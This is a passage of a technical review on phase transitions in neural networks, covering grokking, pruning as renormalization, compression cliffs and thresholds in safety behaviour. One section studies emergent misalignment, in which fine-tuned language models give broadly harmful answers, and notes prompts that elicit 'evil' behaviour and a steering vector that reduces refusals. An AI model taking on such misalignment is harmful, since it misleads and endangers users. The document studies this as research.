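Some changes of features are true phase transitions, but in a variable other than the number of steps. Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel gave an early theory of it in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). They trained networks to equilibrium with noisy gradient descent, so the results no longer depended on the number of steps. Their control parameters were the number of examples, the noise and the width.

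In one of their two tasks, the network learned a function with a linear part and a cubic part, both depending on a single hidden direction in the input. The order parameter was the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. They found that the outcome depends on the combination

$$u = \frac{P^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where P is the number of examples, σ² the noise, d the number of inputs, N the width and σ<sub>a</sub>²/N the variance that each output weight would have with no training data. Below u ≈ 30.2 every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At that value, states with an overlap near 1 become equally favourable, and some neurons jump to them, like the first droplets in a condensing vapour.

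The smallest networks had 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, and the transition occurred at σ² ≈ 0.18. When Rubin and colleagues increased the width, input size and dataset size together, the change became sharper and stayed near the predicted value, as a phase transition requires. The new features also reduced the amount of data needed to learn the cubic part. The researchers estimate that a network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn it.

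The second task was addition modulo 401, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 400. The theory predicts that only some neurons have learned the pattern when σ² is between about 0.227 and 0.175. The error falls by about 30% over that range.

The data and noise enter u only through P/σ², the ratio that sets the cutoff in ridge regression. With a fixed kernel, raising this ratio reveals one mode after another. When features can change, raising it can also cause a phase transition in the network. The ratio is then a control parameter of the network by the definitions used here, though it still sets a resolution for the target.

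This theory does not include training time as a variable, and its main calculation averages over the data in a way that removes the gap between training and test performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits the theory with showing that longer training can make the two states exchange stability. That claim goes further than the equilibrium argument, in which the data, noise and width determine which state is favoured and training time affects only whether the network has reached it.

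A network can take a long time to reach the new state because the old one remains locally stable at a first-order transition. Noise has to push the network over a barrier, as in the hysteresis of a magnet. In this model the height of the barrier is proportional to the input dimension, d. If the barrier is 0.05 per input dimension, in units of the noise, the typical waiting time is proportional to e<sup>7.5</sup>, about 1,800, for 150 inputs and to e<sup>15</sup>, about 3.3 million, for 300. The step at which a run changes state is also partly random and can differ between seeds. By contrast, a delay caused by small initial weights varies little between runs whose weights start at the same size.

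### Emergent misalignment during a run

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers then looked for when it begins during training.

To make their experiment as small as they could, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used rank-1 low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At rank 1, its simplest form, each added matrix is the product of two vectors, so a researcher can follow each vector's direction through training. For each step, the team calculated the cosine of the angle between two lines, one from the vector's current position to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. A cosine of −1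 means the path was straight, and +1 means it reversed. They found a sharp turn within a narrow window of steps, which they linked to the onset of misaligned behaviour and described as a phase transition.

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch found that a model's outputs changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pull on the weights at each step. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch also estimated that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and declined after style and persona had changed. A detector of overall change would therefore mostly detect changes in style.

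In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the turn. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, with about 700 steps in each phase. Every 25 steps, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Misalignment appeared soon after the risky training began. The vectors turned sharply near step 200, but the model's behaviour didn't change at that point, and the turn didn't recur in the later phases. Instead, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

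This is evidence against using the turn as a general marker of misalignment, but it is weakened by the fact that Rao and colleagues measured the turn with a single rank-1 adapter and misalignment with a larger set of rank-32 adapters. They report similar patterns in both configurations, but a comparison within the same runs would be more convincing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a mismatch as unsurprising, since internal and behavioural transitions may happen at different times and may not be equally abrupt.

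Converting scores into probabilities may cause some sudden changes. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five small models on ten sentences whose correct last word had a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". Their order parameter combined the model's probabilities with the similarity between the words' embeddings (the vectors that represent them). It often jumped within a single step. On several sentences it still jumped when LoRA kept the embeddings frozen, so changes in the embeddings could not have caused those jumps.

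They attribute the jumps to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The score gap between the two words grows smoothly, but the probability changes little until the gap reaches the steep part of the curve. A sentence resolves within T steps if

$$\eta T(1-G) \gtrsim 1,$$

where G is the similarity between the two words' embeddings. At G = 0.85 this takes 4.7 times as many steps as at G = 0.30. The frozen embeddings don't rule out every internal transition, because LoRA still changes the layers that produce the scores. Even so, the experiment shows that a jump at one step needs no jump in the part of the network that seems most closely tied to it.

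None of these fine-tuning experiments shows that the change sharpens as some measure of size increases, so "phase transition" applies to them only in its broad sense. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models from 4 to 671 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. But they measured how severe the misalignment was, not how narrow the window of steps was, and models of different sizes are different systems.

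### What sets the step

Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment gives the most detailed timings. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared consistently in only two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 of 40, by which point it had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Since step 8 is only a fifth of the way through the steps, Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that misalignment comes late in training holds only relative to learning the task.

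For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with the other. A checkpoint counted as safe if 720 sentence completions showed no statistically significant difference from the secure-code copy. The twofold gap between seeds could reflect chance in the training or only in the measurement. With ten times as many completions, the same weights might have failed the test at an earlier step.

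The order changed when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and their last safe checkpoints came at step 4 or earlier, when training loss had completed an average of 39% of its eventual fall. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical harm is so close to the behaviours in their test that the model can't learn one without the other.

The format of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They could also use the original model's activations to predict which questions would draw harmful answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful on questions further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models also don't always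 learn a common misalignment direction from different datasets. In one model, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04.

Rao and colleagues found that answer length explained most of a model's apparent lasting resistance to misalignment after safe training. At first, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on risky advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time.

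Training loss may be a better measure of fine-tuning progress than the number of steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually rose with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. For one model trained on financial advice, they tested 29 learning-rate schedules and found none that gave better alignment at the same or a lower loss. The small differences between schedules shrank as the number of test answers grew, which suggests that they were mostly noise.

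This seems to conflict with another of Schreiber and Goldstein's results. They cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. But a task score can level off while the training loss keeps falling. The slower run may have stopped at a higher loss, in which case the two results agree.

### Why a step count is not enough

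The number of examples in a fine-tuning step varies between experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein use 128 examples per step, so eight steps cover 1,024. Rao and colleagues list a batch size of 2 but equate five steps with 40 examples. This implies eight examples per step, perhaps because the program combined four batches before each update. Their eight steps therefore cover 64 examples.

The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. With a fixed kernel, progress depends on their product, ηt, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 make the same progress as 1,000 steps at 0.01. If the rate varies during the run, the sum of the rates replaces ηt, and the first few steps of a gradual warm-up contribute very little. Both can vary within a single paper. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produced emergent misalignment with two passes through the data for models of 7 to 20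 billion parameters, and with seven passes at a different learning rate for 70-billion-parameter models.

Batch size also affects the noise, because averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient by B. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so at a given value of ηt, the accumulated noise has a variance proportional to η/B. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps preserves the average path but halves this variance. If the change is a smooth drift, it takes twice as many steps. If noise has to carry the network over a barrier, the number of steps can grow far more, because it depends exponentially on the ratio of the barrier to the noise. When that ratio is 5, halving the noise raises the exponential factor from e<sup>5</sup>, about 150, to e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000.

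Even ηt is only a rough guide for language models. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a mode's learning speed is no longer proportional to its eigenvalue.

Because fine-tuning steps change the weights, the step count is a control parameter of the network under the classification procedure set out earlier. It is unusual because the data, learning rate and batch size resemble the field and temperature applied to a magnet, while the step count resembles the time the magnet has had to respond. Readers therefore learn little about an experiment from "1,000 steps" unless they also know the other settings.

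### When behaviour breaks after n steps

If a model's behaviour breaks after n steps, then n updates of that kind, starting from those weights, are enough to produce the change. But n does not measure the model's resistance to misalignment. Comparing n between two models requires the same data, batch size and learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the learning rate separately for each model, so we can't use their safe steps to rank DeepSeek-V3.1 against Qwen3-235B.

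An experimenter needs a control run on harmless data of the same format and length, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code runs, to attribute the break to harmful content. Without a control, n could reflect the damage that any fine-tuning does, or a habit such as answering briefly.

Attributing n, the number of fine-tuning steps before a model's behaviour changes, to the optimizer requires varying the optimizer's settings and measuring how n changes. If n doubles when the learning rate halves, the parameters probably have to move a certain distance before the behaviour changes. If n stays the same when only the random seed changes, noise probably has little effect on it. Both conclusions require comparing n across runs.

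It also doesn't show that the new behaviour became favoured at step n. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution to the training task than harmful behaviour confined to one subject. The broad solution may therefore be favoured from the start, even in models that learn the narrow task first.

The weights just before step n are not necessarily safe either. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training some models early, then gave them system prompts designed to bring out misalignment, including one that told the model to be evil. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code copy. In this model, most of the change had happened before the ordinary test could detect it.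 The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 had changed less. Under the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code copy.

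## Pruning fraction

A pruning fraction, like a step count, leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Two networks that have each lost 60% of their weights can differ in which weights went and in whether anyone retrained the rest. Researchers report this kind of number for at least five operations, which fare differently on the earlier tests for a scale variable:

| Operation | What goes | Do two rounds equal one larger round? | What makes up for the loss? |
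|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | Weights or neurons chosen by chance | Yes, statistically | At most a rescaling of the survivors |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | The smallest weights, all at once | Yes | Nothing |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | The smallest weights, in rounds with retraining | No | Retraining, in part |
| Layer removal | Whole layers | Not in general | Nothing, unless retraining follows |
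| Low-rank truncation | The weakest patterns in each weight matrix | Yes | Nothing |

Deleting the smallest half of the weights, and then the smallest half of what is left, removes the same weights as deleting the smallest three-quarters at once. Low-rank truncation, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns and keeps the strongest, behaves the same way. Keeping the strongest 100 patterns and then the strongest 50 of those gives the same result as keeping the strongest 50 from the start. Truncation resembles the spectral cutoff of the previous section, but nobody adjusts a noise parameter to account for the missing patterns.

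If the system is the network used after pruning, the fraction removed is a control parameter in all five cases, because pruning changes the network's answers. The fraction could be a scale variable only if an analyst treats the pruned copy as a simpler description of the original, as in explicit renormalization. Random deletion is the furthest from coarse-graining, since it ignores what the network has learned. This classification is an inference from the definitions.

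### Random deletion as dilution

Physicists dilute a magnet by removing atoms or bonds at random. Percolation theory gives the point at which the remaining bonds no longer connect one side to the other. Take a hierarchical lattice in which each large bond consists of two parallel routes, each made of two small bonds. If a small bond survives with probability p, the large bond still connects its ends with probability

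$$p' = 1-(1-p^2)^2.$$

The fixed point between 0 and 1 is at p ≈ 0.618. If 60% of the smallest bonds survive, then after seven rounds of coarse-graining a large bond connects its ends only 27% of the time. If 64% survive, that rises to 92%. Deleting bonds sets the starting value of p, and coarse-graining then changes it. The fraction deleted is therefore the control parameter, and the length of a bond is the scale variable.

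Dense neural networks have so many parallel routes that pruning disconnects them only after removing nearly all their connections. If a fraction p of the connections remains in a network with n neurons per layer, each neuron keeps np outgoing connections on average. Signals die out if this average is below 1. At 0.5, for example, a neuron reaches an average of only 0.03 neurons five layers later. The percolation threshold is therefore near p = 1/n, which means removing 99% of the connections in layers of 100 neurons and 99.9% in layers of 1,000. Disconnection therefore can't explain a collapse at 60% pruning in a wide, dense network.

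Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, avoided this limit by deleting neurons instead of connections. They used dropout, which switches off a new random set of neurons each time the network runs. People normally apply dropout only during training, but Pan and colleagues set separate rates for training and testing in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They consider dropout a cleaner external control than magnitude pruning, where the weights removed depend on what the network has learned.

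Three regimes appear as the number of training images varies from 10,000 to 60,000. At low dropout, the test loss falls as a power of the number of images. With little dropout in training but a lot in testing, the loss rises with more images. With heavy dropout in training, the network learns almost nothing and more images make no difference. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different dataset sizes cross at a test dropout rate of about 0.60. Even in the narrowest networks tested, with 50 neurons per layer, the chance of losing an entire layer at that rate is about one in 100 billion, so the network is still connected.

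Pan and colleagues interpret the crossing as similar to a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, which occurs in some two-dimensional magnets and makes the correlation length grow faster than any power law near the critical point. Their BKT fit implies that the critical region should narrow by about 20% between 10,000 and 60,000 images. An ordinary power law with their fitted exponent, ν ≈ 8, implies the same narrowing, so the range of sizes is too small to distinguish the two forms, although the BKT form fitted somewhat better on average. Neither form fits closely by the usual standard. The best reduced chi-squared for the example above is 26.6, whereas a value of 1 would mean that the points scatter around the fit by about as much as their error bars.

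Treating dataset size as system size is also debatable, because a larger dataset produces a different trained network. A simpler explanation for the crossing may be that networks trained on more data are more confident, and confident mistakes add more to the loss. Giving the correct digit a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while giving it 0.1% adds 6.9. The accuracy curves, which ignore confidence, were not steep enough to locate a critical point. Better evidence for a transition is that wider networks had a sharper boundary, along the training-dropout axis, between networks that learn and those that can't.

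### Iterative pruning as a renormalization scheme

Most claims that pruning is coarse-graining concern iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a network, removes its smallest weights, retrains the rest and repeats. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used it in 2019 to support the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match its performance when trained alone. In later experiments, winning tickets found on one task often worked on related ones.

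Redman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Universality of Winning Tickets*, compared this with the way different magnets behave alike near a critical point. They also drew on a scaling law that Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues reported in 2020, in which a network's error follows a power of d<sub>C</sub> − d while the density d, the share of weights left, is between d<sub>L</sub> and d<sub>C</sub>. Redman and colleagues compared this law with the power law for a magnet's magnetization just below T<sub>c</sub>. But the magnet's law ends in a singularity, while a power law that holds only over a limited range, as the network's does, can be part of a smooth curve. Redman and colleagues could not measure the pruning exponent reliably because they had few random seeds and a formula with several adjustable parameters.

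The main argument is a formal analogy between neural networks and spin systems, in which activations correspond to spins, weights and biases to couplings, and the loss to the energy. One round of pruning applies a mask M, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and then a refinement F, which retrains the remaining weights, sometimes after rewinding them to earlier values. The parameters θ become θ′ = F(M(θ)), and the activations a become a′, calculated from θ′.

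In a block-spin calculation, a projection operator P records which block spins go with which original spins. Redman and colleagues define one for pruning that equals 1 when a′ is what the pruned network computes and 0 otherwise. They then check three conditions from a standard textbook:

- P is never negative. This holds because P is always 0 or 1.
- P respects the symmetry of the system. They argue that pruning only removes parameters, so the formula for each activation keeps its form until an entire layer disappears.
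- P adds up to 1 over all possible new activations. This holds if the experimenter fixes the random seed and the order of the training examples, because each starting network then leads to exactly one pruned network.

To find the relevant parts of a network, they measure each block's share of the total weight magnitude after each round. If a block's share is M<sub>i</sub>(n) after n rounds, its eigenvalue is

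$$\lambda_i = \frac{M_i(n+1)}{M_i(n)},$$

averaged over rounds. A block is relevant if its share grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. An exponent σ<sub>i</sub>, positive for relevant blocks, corrects for the amount pruned in each round.

Redman and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier with four groups of layers, on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first three groups were relevant and the last was irrelevant on both sets. Tickets were already known to transfer between these tasks. The last group's exponent was −0.68 on one dataset and −0.05 on the other, but −0.10 and −0.16 when the network started from weights trained on a larger image collection. In BERT, a language model with 12 layers, the exponents were almost identical across ten tasks. Every layer except the first had exponents between −0.010 and 0.018, and Redman and colleagues take this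 as a sign that BERT is near a fixed point.

The BERT agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Redman and colleagues say in a footnote that the masks for all ten tasks came from the same pre-trained model, so pruning removed the same weights each time. Each ResNet-50 and BERT result also comes from a single experiment.

A further problem with the eigenvalues is that shares must add up to 1. When one block's share falls, another's has to rise, so any uneven pruning rule produces both relevant and irrelevant blocks. The eigenvalues also can't stay constant. Suppose two blocks start with equal shares, and each round leaves 90% of the magnitude in one and 80% in the other. The first block's eigenvalue is 1.059 in the first round and 1.027 in the eleventh, and it approaches 1 as the block's share approaches 100%. Redman and colleagues justify treating the eigenvalues as constant by citing standard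 errors under 5%. But if each round removes 20% of the weights, an exponent of 0.15 corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.03, so an error of a few per cent would be as large as the eigenvalue's difference from 1.

*Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (Hassan, 2023), a follow-up thesis, accepts the argument and treats different parameter densities as different scales. It explains the symmetry condition as a ban on couplings that the original system could not have had. It also extends the pruning experiments to networks that learn the energy function of a mechanical system, and tests whether tickets transfer between a nonlinear oscillator and a chaotic system.

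### What the three conditions leave out

The conditions exclude very few procedures. Any procedure with a fixed seed meets the first and third, because it gives one result for each starting network. Any change to the weights that keeps the architecture meets the second in the form that Redman and colleagues use. Deleting weights at random or replacing every weight with a number from a fixed random list would therefore qualify, even though the latter destroys everything the network has learned.

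In a magnet, the conditions come with an equation that determines the new couplings by summing over all arrangements of the old spins, with the projection operator inside the sum. Hassan shows how this keeps the partition function, and with it the magnet's bulk properties, exactly the same. Pruning has no such sum. The new weights come from a mask and more training, and nothing guarantees that the network's outputs stay the same.

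Pruning also lacks a notion of distance. Blocking makes a magnet's grid coarser, but pruning removes connections and leaves the neurons in place, unless it cuts a neuron off completely. Removing spins from a square grid also creates new couplings between the remaining spins, whereas pruning never creates a connection.

Ordering weights by size might replace distance, as ordering modes by eigenvalue does in the kernel scheme described earlier. But the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero and pass positive ones unchanged, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. Magnitude pruning would then remove different weights, so it may fail a stricter reading of the symmetry condition.

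Retraining is the strongest part of the analogy between pruning and coarse-graining, but also a weakness. It adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, much as the couplings of a magnet change to offset the coarser spacing. Pesce found that performance falls quickly without retraining. But a magnet's new couplings depend only on its old ones, while retraining uses the data again. The pruned network can therefore learn something that the network did not contain before pruning, which is impossible in coarse-graining because each step can only lose information.

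The rounds also violate the composition rule, which would make several moderate rounds equivalent to one large cut to the same density. Frankle and Carbin found that the moderate rounds give better tickets. Redman and colleagues point out that numerical renormalization of magnets also works best in small steps. In magnets, however, the difference comes from approximation and sampling error, and an exact calculation gives the same answer either way. No exact version of pruning is available for comparison. For a trained network, density is a control parameter, and iterative pruning is a gentle way to change it.

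### The cliffs of 2026

If density is a control parameter, it could have a critical value. Pesce looked for one by pruning small networks in 5,000 equal steps, with retraining after each. The accuracy of a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits collapsed when less than 1% of its connections remained. On a harder set of Japanese characters, the same architecture collapsed at about 1.2%, so the threshold depends on the task. Accuracy near the collapse followed a power law in the distance from the critical density, but the exponents were unreliable for the four-layer network on the Japanese characters. Pesce did not test whether the change gets sharper as networks get larger.

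Whether a small network can learn depends on how its connections are arranged as well as on their density. Pesce randomly swapped the ends of the connections that survived pruning, keeping the number of connections at each neuron the same. The rewired networks could still learn, though less well than the original, but networks with the same number of connections placed entirely at random could not be trained. A percolation threshold also depends on how the bonds are arranged, but in a pruned network, training has shaped the arrangement.

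Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, found cliffs in larger image classifiers. VGG16, a convolutional network, collapsed at about 98% sparsity when they removed single weights and at about 90% when they removed whole channels. A vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, collapsed at about 60% when they removed whole units. They suggest that transformers have less redundancy and more tightly coupled layers. However, the transformer classified images from a larger and harder dataset than VGG16 did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

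Liu and colleagues call the boundary an intrinsic property of the model because both one-shot and iterative pruning led to a cliff. Their results support the weaker claim that every method has a boundary somewhere. To avoid the cliff, VGG16 had to keep about 2% of the network when they pruned weights and about 10% when they pruned channels. Their own method also moves the boundary. It prunes a network past the cliff and then restores a few of the most important connections, which raised accuracy by up to 4.77 percentage points at the same sparsity.

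Some of these cliffs look steep because the horizontal axis plots sparsity rather than the fraction of weights remaining. Going from 98% to 99% sparsity looks like a small step but removes half of the remaining weights. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of ResNet20, a small network, fell from 83.3% to 77.6% as sparsity rose from 98.08% to 98.83%. That step removes 39% of the remaining weights, so a loss of under six points is quite gradual. The vision transformer's collapse is harder to explain this way, because it happened between 64% and 71% sparsity, a step that removes only 19% of the remaining weights.

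*Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews how compression damages language models' performance. It attributes much of a model's tolerance to its residual connections, through which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. If the corrections are small, removing a middle layer changes little, although removing the last layer can be disastrous. The paper cites Llama-2-70B, which kept most of its accuracy on a broad knowledge test after losing 40% of its layers.

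The same team published *Phase transitions in large language model compression* in 2026. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, summarizes its thresholds:

| Method | Where performance collapses |
|---|---|
| Removing whole units | 30% to 45% sparsity |
| Removing single weights | 55% to 65% sparsity |
| Low-rank truncation | 16% to 40% reduction, depending on the strategy |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) | 3 bits per weight |

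The thresholds in this table differ up to fourfold between methods, so no single fraction marks the limit of a language model. The threshold also depends on what is measured. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, a 2026 study of twelve public models, losses rose steeply once more than 20% of the weights were removed, well before the collapse in the table. Capabilities also declined unevenly and in no fixed order. The two papers agree better on quantization, where losses were large at 3 bits and small at 4 bits or more. But no whole number of bits lies between 3 and 4, so a steep smooth curve would look the same as a jump. At 3 bits, the loss also depended on how many weights shared a scaling factor.

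According to Gupta, the 2026 paper attributes the collapses to three orthogonal kinds of redundancy, one each for pruning, quantization and low-rank truncation. If these were fully independent, combining the methods would cause no extra damage. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) proves that low-rank truncation and quantization are not orthogonal and finds that combining them degrades language models significantly. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) finds that order also matters and that the stronger of two compressions should come later. The total compression ratio is therefore not a single control parameter, because the same ratio can produce different networks.

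### Layer removal and the depth of a decision

The most specific explanation of a cliff concerns layer removal. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models multiple-choice questions. They determined which answer each layer favoured by passing that layer's activations straight to the part of the model that normally produces the output. The decision margin is the score of the correct option minus the score of its strongest rival, averaged over questions.

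In most cases the margin stayed negative through the early layers and then turned positive abruptly, around layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues then removed layers one at a time, each time removing the one that changed the activations least. Accuracy held up as long as the removed layers all came after the transition. Once pruning reached the earlier layers, the margin stayed negative through to the output and accuracy collapsed.

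Across models and tasks, the depth of the transition correlated with the critical pruning ratio at r = −0.96. Models with later transitions tolerated less pruning. Counting the layers after the transition gives much the same result. Llama3-8B has its transition at about layer 18 of 32, with roughly 40% of its layers remaining, while Qwen3-4B has its transition at layer 30 of 36, with 17% remaining. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two Llama models have transitions at nearly the same depth, and much of the correlation may come from the difference between them and Qwen.

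The transition depth behaves like the crossover length of a magnet, an internal length scale. When the system's total size falls below that length, the system stops working as usual. An inference from this analogy is that the critical pruning ratio depends on how many layers the model has and how many it needs for a particular decision, so it is not a fundamental constant of the model.

Results from fine-tuning after pruning are consistent with this. Fine-tuning partly restored the transition in Llama3-8B after 12 of its 32 layers were removed, but not after 13 or 14 were. The depth depends on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, removing layers 17 and 18 cut accuracy to 55%, while removing layers 18 and 19 cut it to 66%. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy was 78% after either cut. Shi and colleagues also found that the layers removed at 25% need not include all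 of those removed at 22%, because their search sometimes restarts to avoid an early collapse. Larger cuts therefore do not always extend smaller ones, whereas along a scale they would.

### Refusal, truthfulness and bias

Pesce, Liu et al. and Shi et al. all measured accuracy, so the sharp drops they found don't show where a model's safety behaviour changes. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger note that comparisons of compression methods have mostly used tests of knowledge. Their own comparison adds safety benchmarks and covers pruning, quantization and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

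General measures of quality are a poor substitute for such tests. Gupta points out that two models can have similar perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, but differ greatly in how well they answer factual questions. A compressed model could therefore become less truthful with no visible threshold in perplexity. If mathematical and coding abilities decline at different rates, there is no reason to expect refusal to change at the same sparsity as either.

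Thresholds in safety scores can also come from a mixture of effects. As noted in the opening section, toxicity scores can drop again under heavy pruning, perhaps because the text has become incoherent. Suppose that refusals fall steadily from 100% to zero between 30% and 60% sparsity, and that coherent answers do the same between 40% and 70%. If the two are independent, the share of answers that are coherent and not refusals peaks at 44%, at 50% sparsity, and then falls to zero at 70%. This fall would look like a return to safety, but it would happen only because the model had stopped writing coherently.

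Present evidence does not support assigning a model a refusal threshold based on one compression method. Accuracy thresholds for the same kind of model differ by tens of percentage points between methods, and retraining changes them again. If the retraining data contains no refusals, a change in the refusal rate could come from the fine-tuning rather than the missing weights. The order in which behaviours fail may be more informative about the model than the pruning fraction. If several unrelated methods made refusals rarer before mathematics declined, that would suggest the model has less redundancy for refusing than for calculating.

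## How to test a knob and what its threshold then supports

Five experiments can help classify a knob and show what kind of change occurs at its threshold. They follow from the definitions and from the behaviour of Ising models, though no source presents them as a series. Each requires the experimenter to have already specified the system.

| Experiment | What to vary | What to plot | What would count against which claim |
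|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The route to a setting: one large step or two smaller ones | The difference between the two results, next to the difference between two repeats of one route | Against a scale variable: the routes differ by more than the repeats |
| Compensation | A second setting, after turning the knob | Several behaviours against the second setting | Against a scale variable: no single value restores all the large-scale behaviour |
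| Collapse | The knob and a second knob, on a grid | Behaviour against a combination of the two | Against the second knob being a size: the curves line up after shifting, with no stretching |
| Size | Text length or model size | The width and midpoint of the change | Against a phase transition: the width levels off above zero, or the midpoint never settles |
| Reversal | The direction and speed of the sweep | Both directions on one graph | Against trapping in an old state: the curves coincide, or the gap closes in moderately slower sweeps |

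### What can go wrong in each experiment

A failure in the composition test is more informative than a pass, because many control parameters, such as sampling temperature, pass it. But a failure can have a trivial cause. To compare 300 fine-tuning steps with 100 steps followed by 200, the experimenter has to carry the optimizer's running averages and the learning-rate schedule across the break, or the restart itself will change the result. Arnold and colleagues' score is convenient here because it doesn't require choosing an order parameter first. It is 0 when an ideal observer can't tell two sets of outputs apart and 1 when the observer always can.

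Compensation can mislead because control parameters can also offset one another. Doubling both the temperature of a magnet and the energy of its bonds leaves every arrangement of spins exactly as probable as before. The two knobs act as a single control parameter because compensation restores even the finest detail, whereas with a scale variable it restores only the large-scale behaviour. The experimenter should choose the compensating value using some behaviours and check it on others. Coin-toss experiments have shown that a steered model and a prompted one can give the same answer and then respond differently to new evidence.

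The persona equation of Bigelow and colleagues predicts that, in a collapse test, the curves of behaviour against steering strength for different numbers of examples will line up after a sideways shift alone. If they also needed stretching, the number of examples would be acting as a size. Rescaling each curve by its own measured width is not a useful test, because almost any family of S-curves would then line up. The test is informative only if a single formula gives all the widths, and it is more convincing if that formula also predicts a curve left out of the fit.

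A reversed sweep requires a system with memory. If every answer starts from a fresh prompt, the order of the temperatures can't affect the results. A temperature sweep therefore has to take place within one text, for instance by lowering the temperature until the model starts to repeat itself and then raising it until the repetition stops. In fine-tuning, the weights retain the effects of earlier training. Rao and colleagues ran such a sweep with risky, then safe, then risky financial advice, although differences in answer length distorted the result.

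### Three model sizes and two invented datasets

This table gives invented numbers for three models from one family, steered with a vector that makes them refuse less. The width is the range of steering strengths over which the refusal rate falls from 90% to 10%.

| Parameters | Steady case: width | Steady case: midpoint | Shrinking case: width | Shrinking case: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
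| 4 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 16 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 1.025 |

In the steady case, the change appears to be a crossover, judging from these sizes. In the shrinking case, the width halves each time the size quadruples and the midpoints approach 1.00, as expected for a phase transition at a steering strength of 1.00.

Three model sizes only weakly support the second conclusion. A power law has two adjustable constants, so three widths leave only one number to check it. If the true width for the largest model were 0.09 instead of the measured 0.075, the widths 0.30, 0.15 and 0.09 would fit a curve that levels off at 0.05, and the change would be a crossover after all. A fourth model with 64 billion parameters would help decide, since the power law predicts a width of about 0.038 and the other curve predicts about 0.066.

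The steady case supports a firmer conclusion. It rules out steady shrinkage at any substantial rate between 1 and 16 billion parameters, but not sharpening in much larger models or a first-order transition that trapping has hidden.

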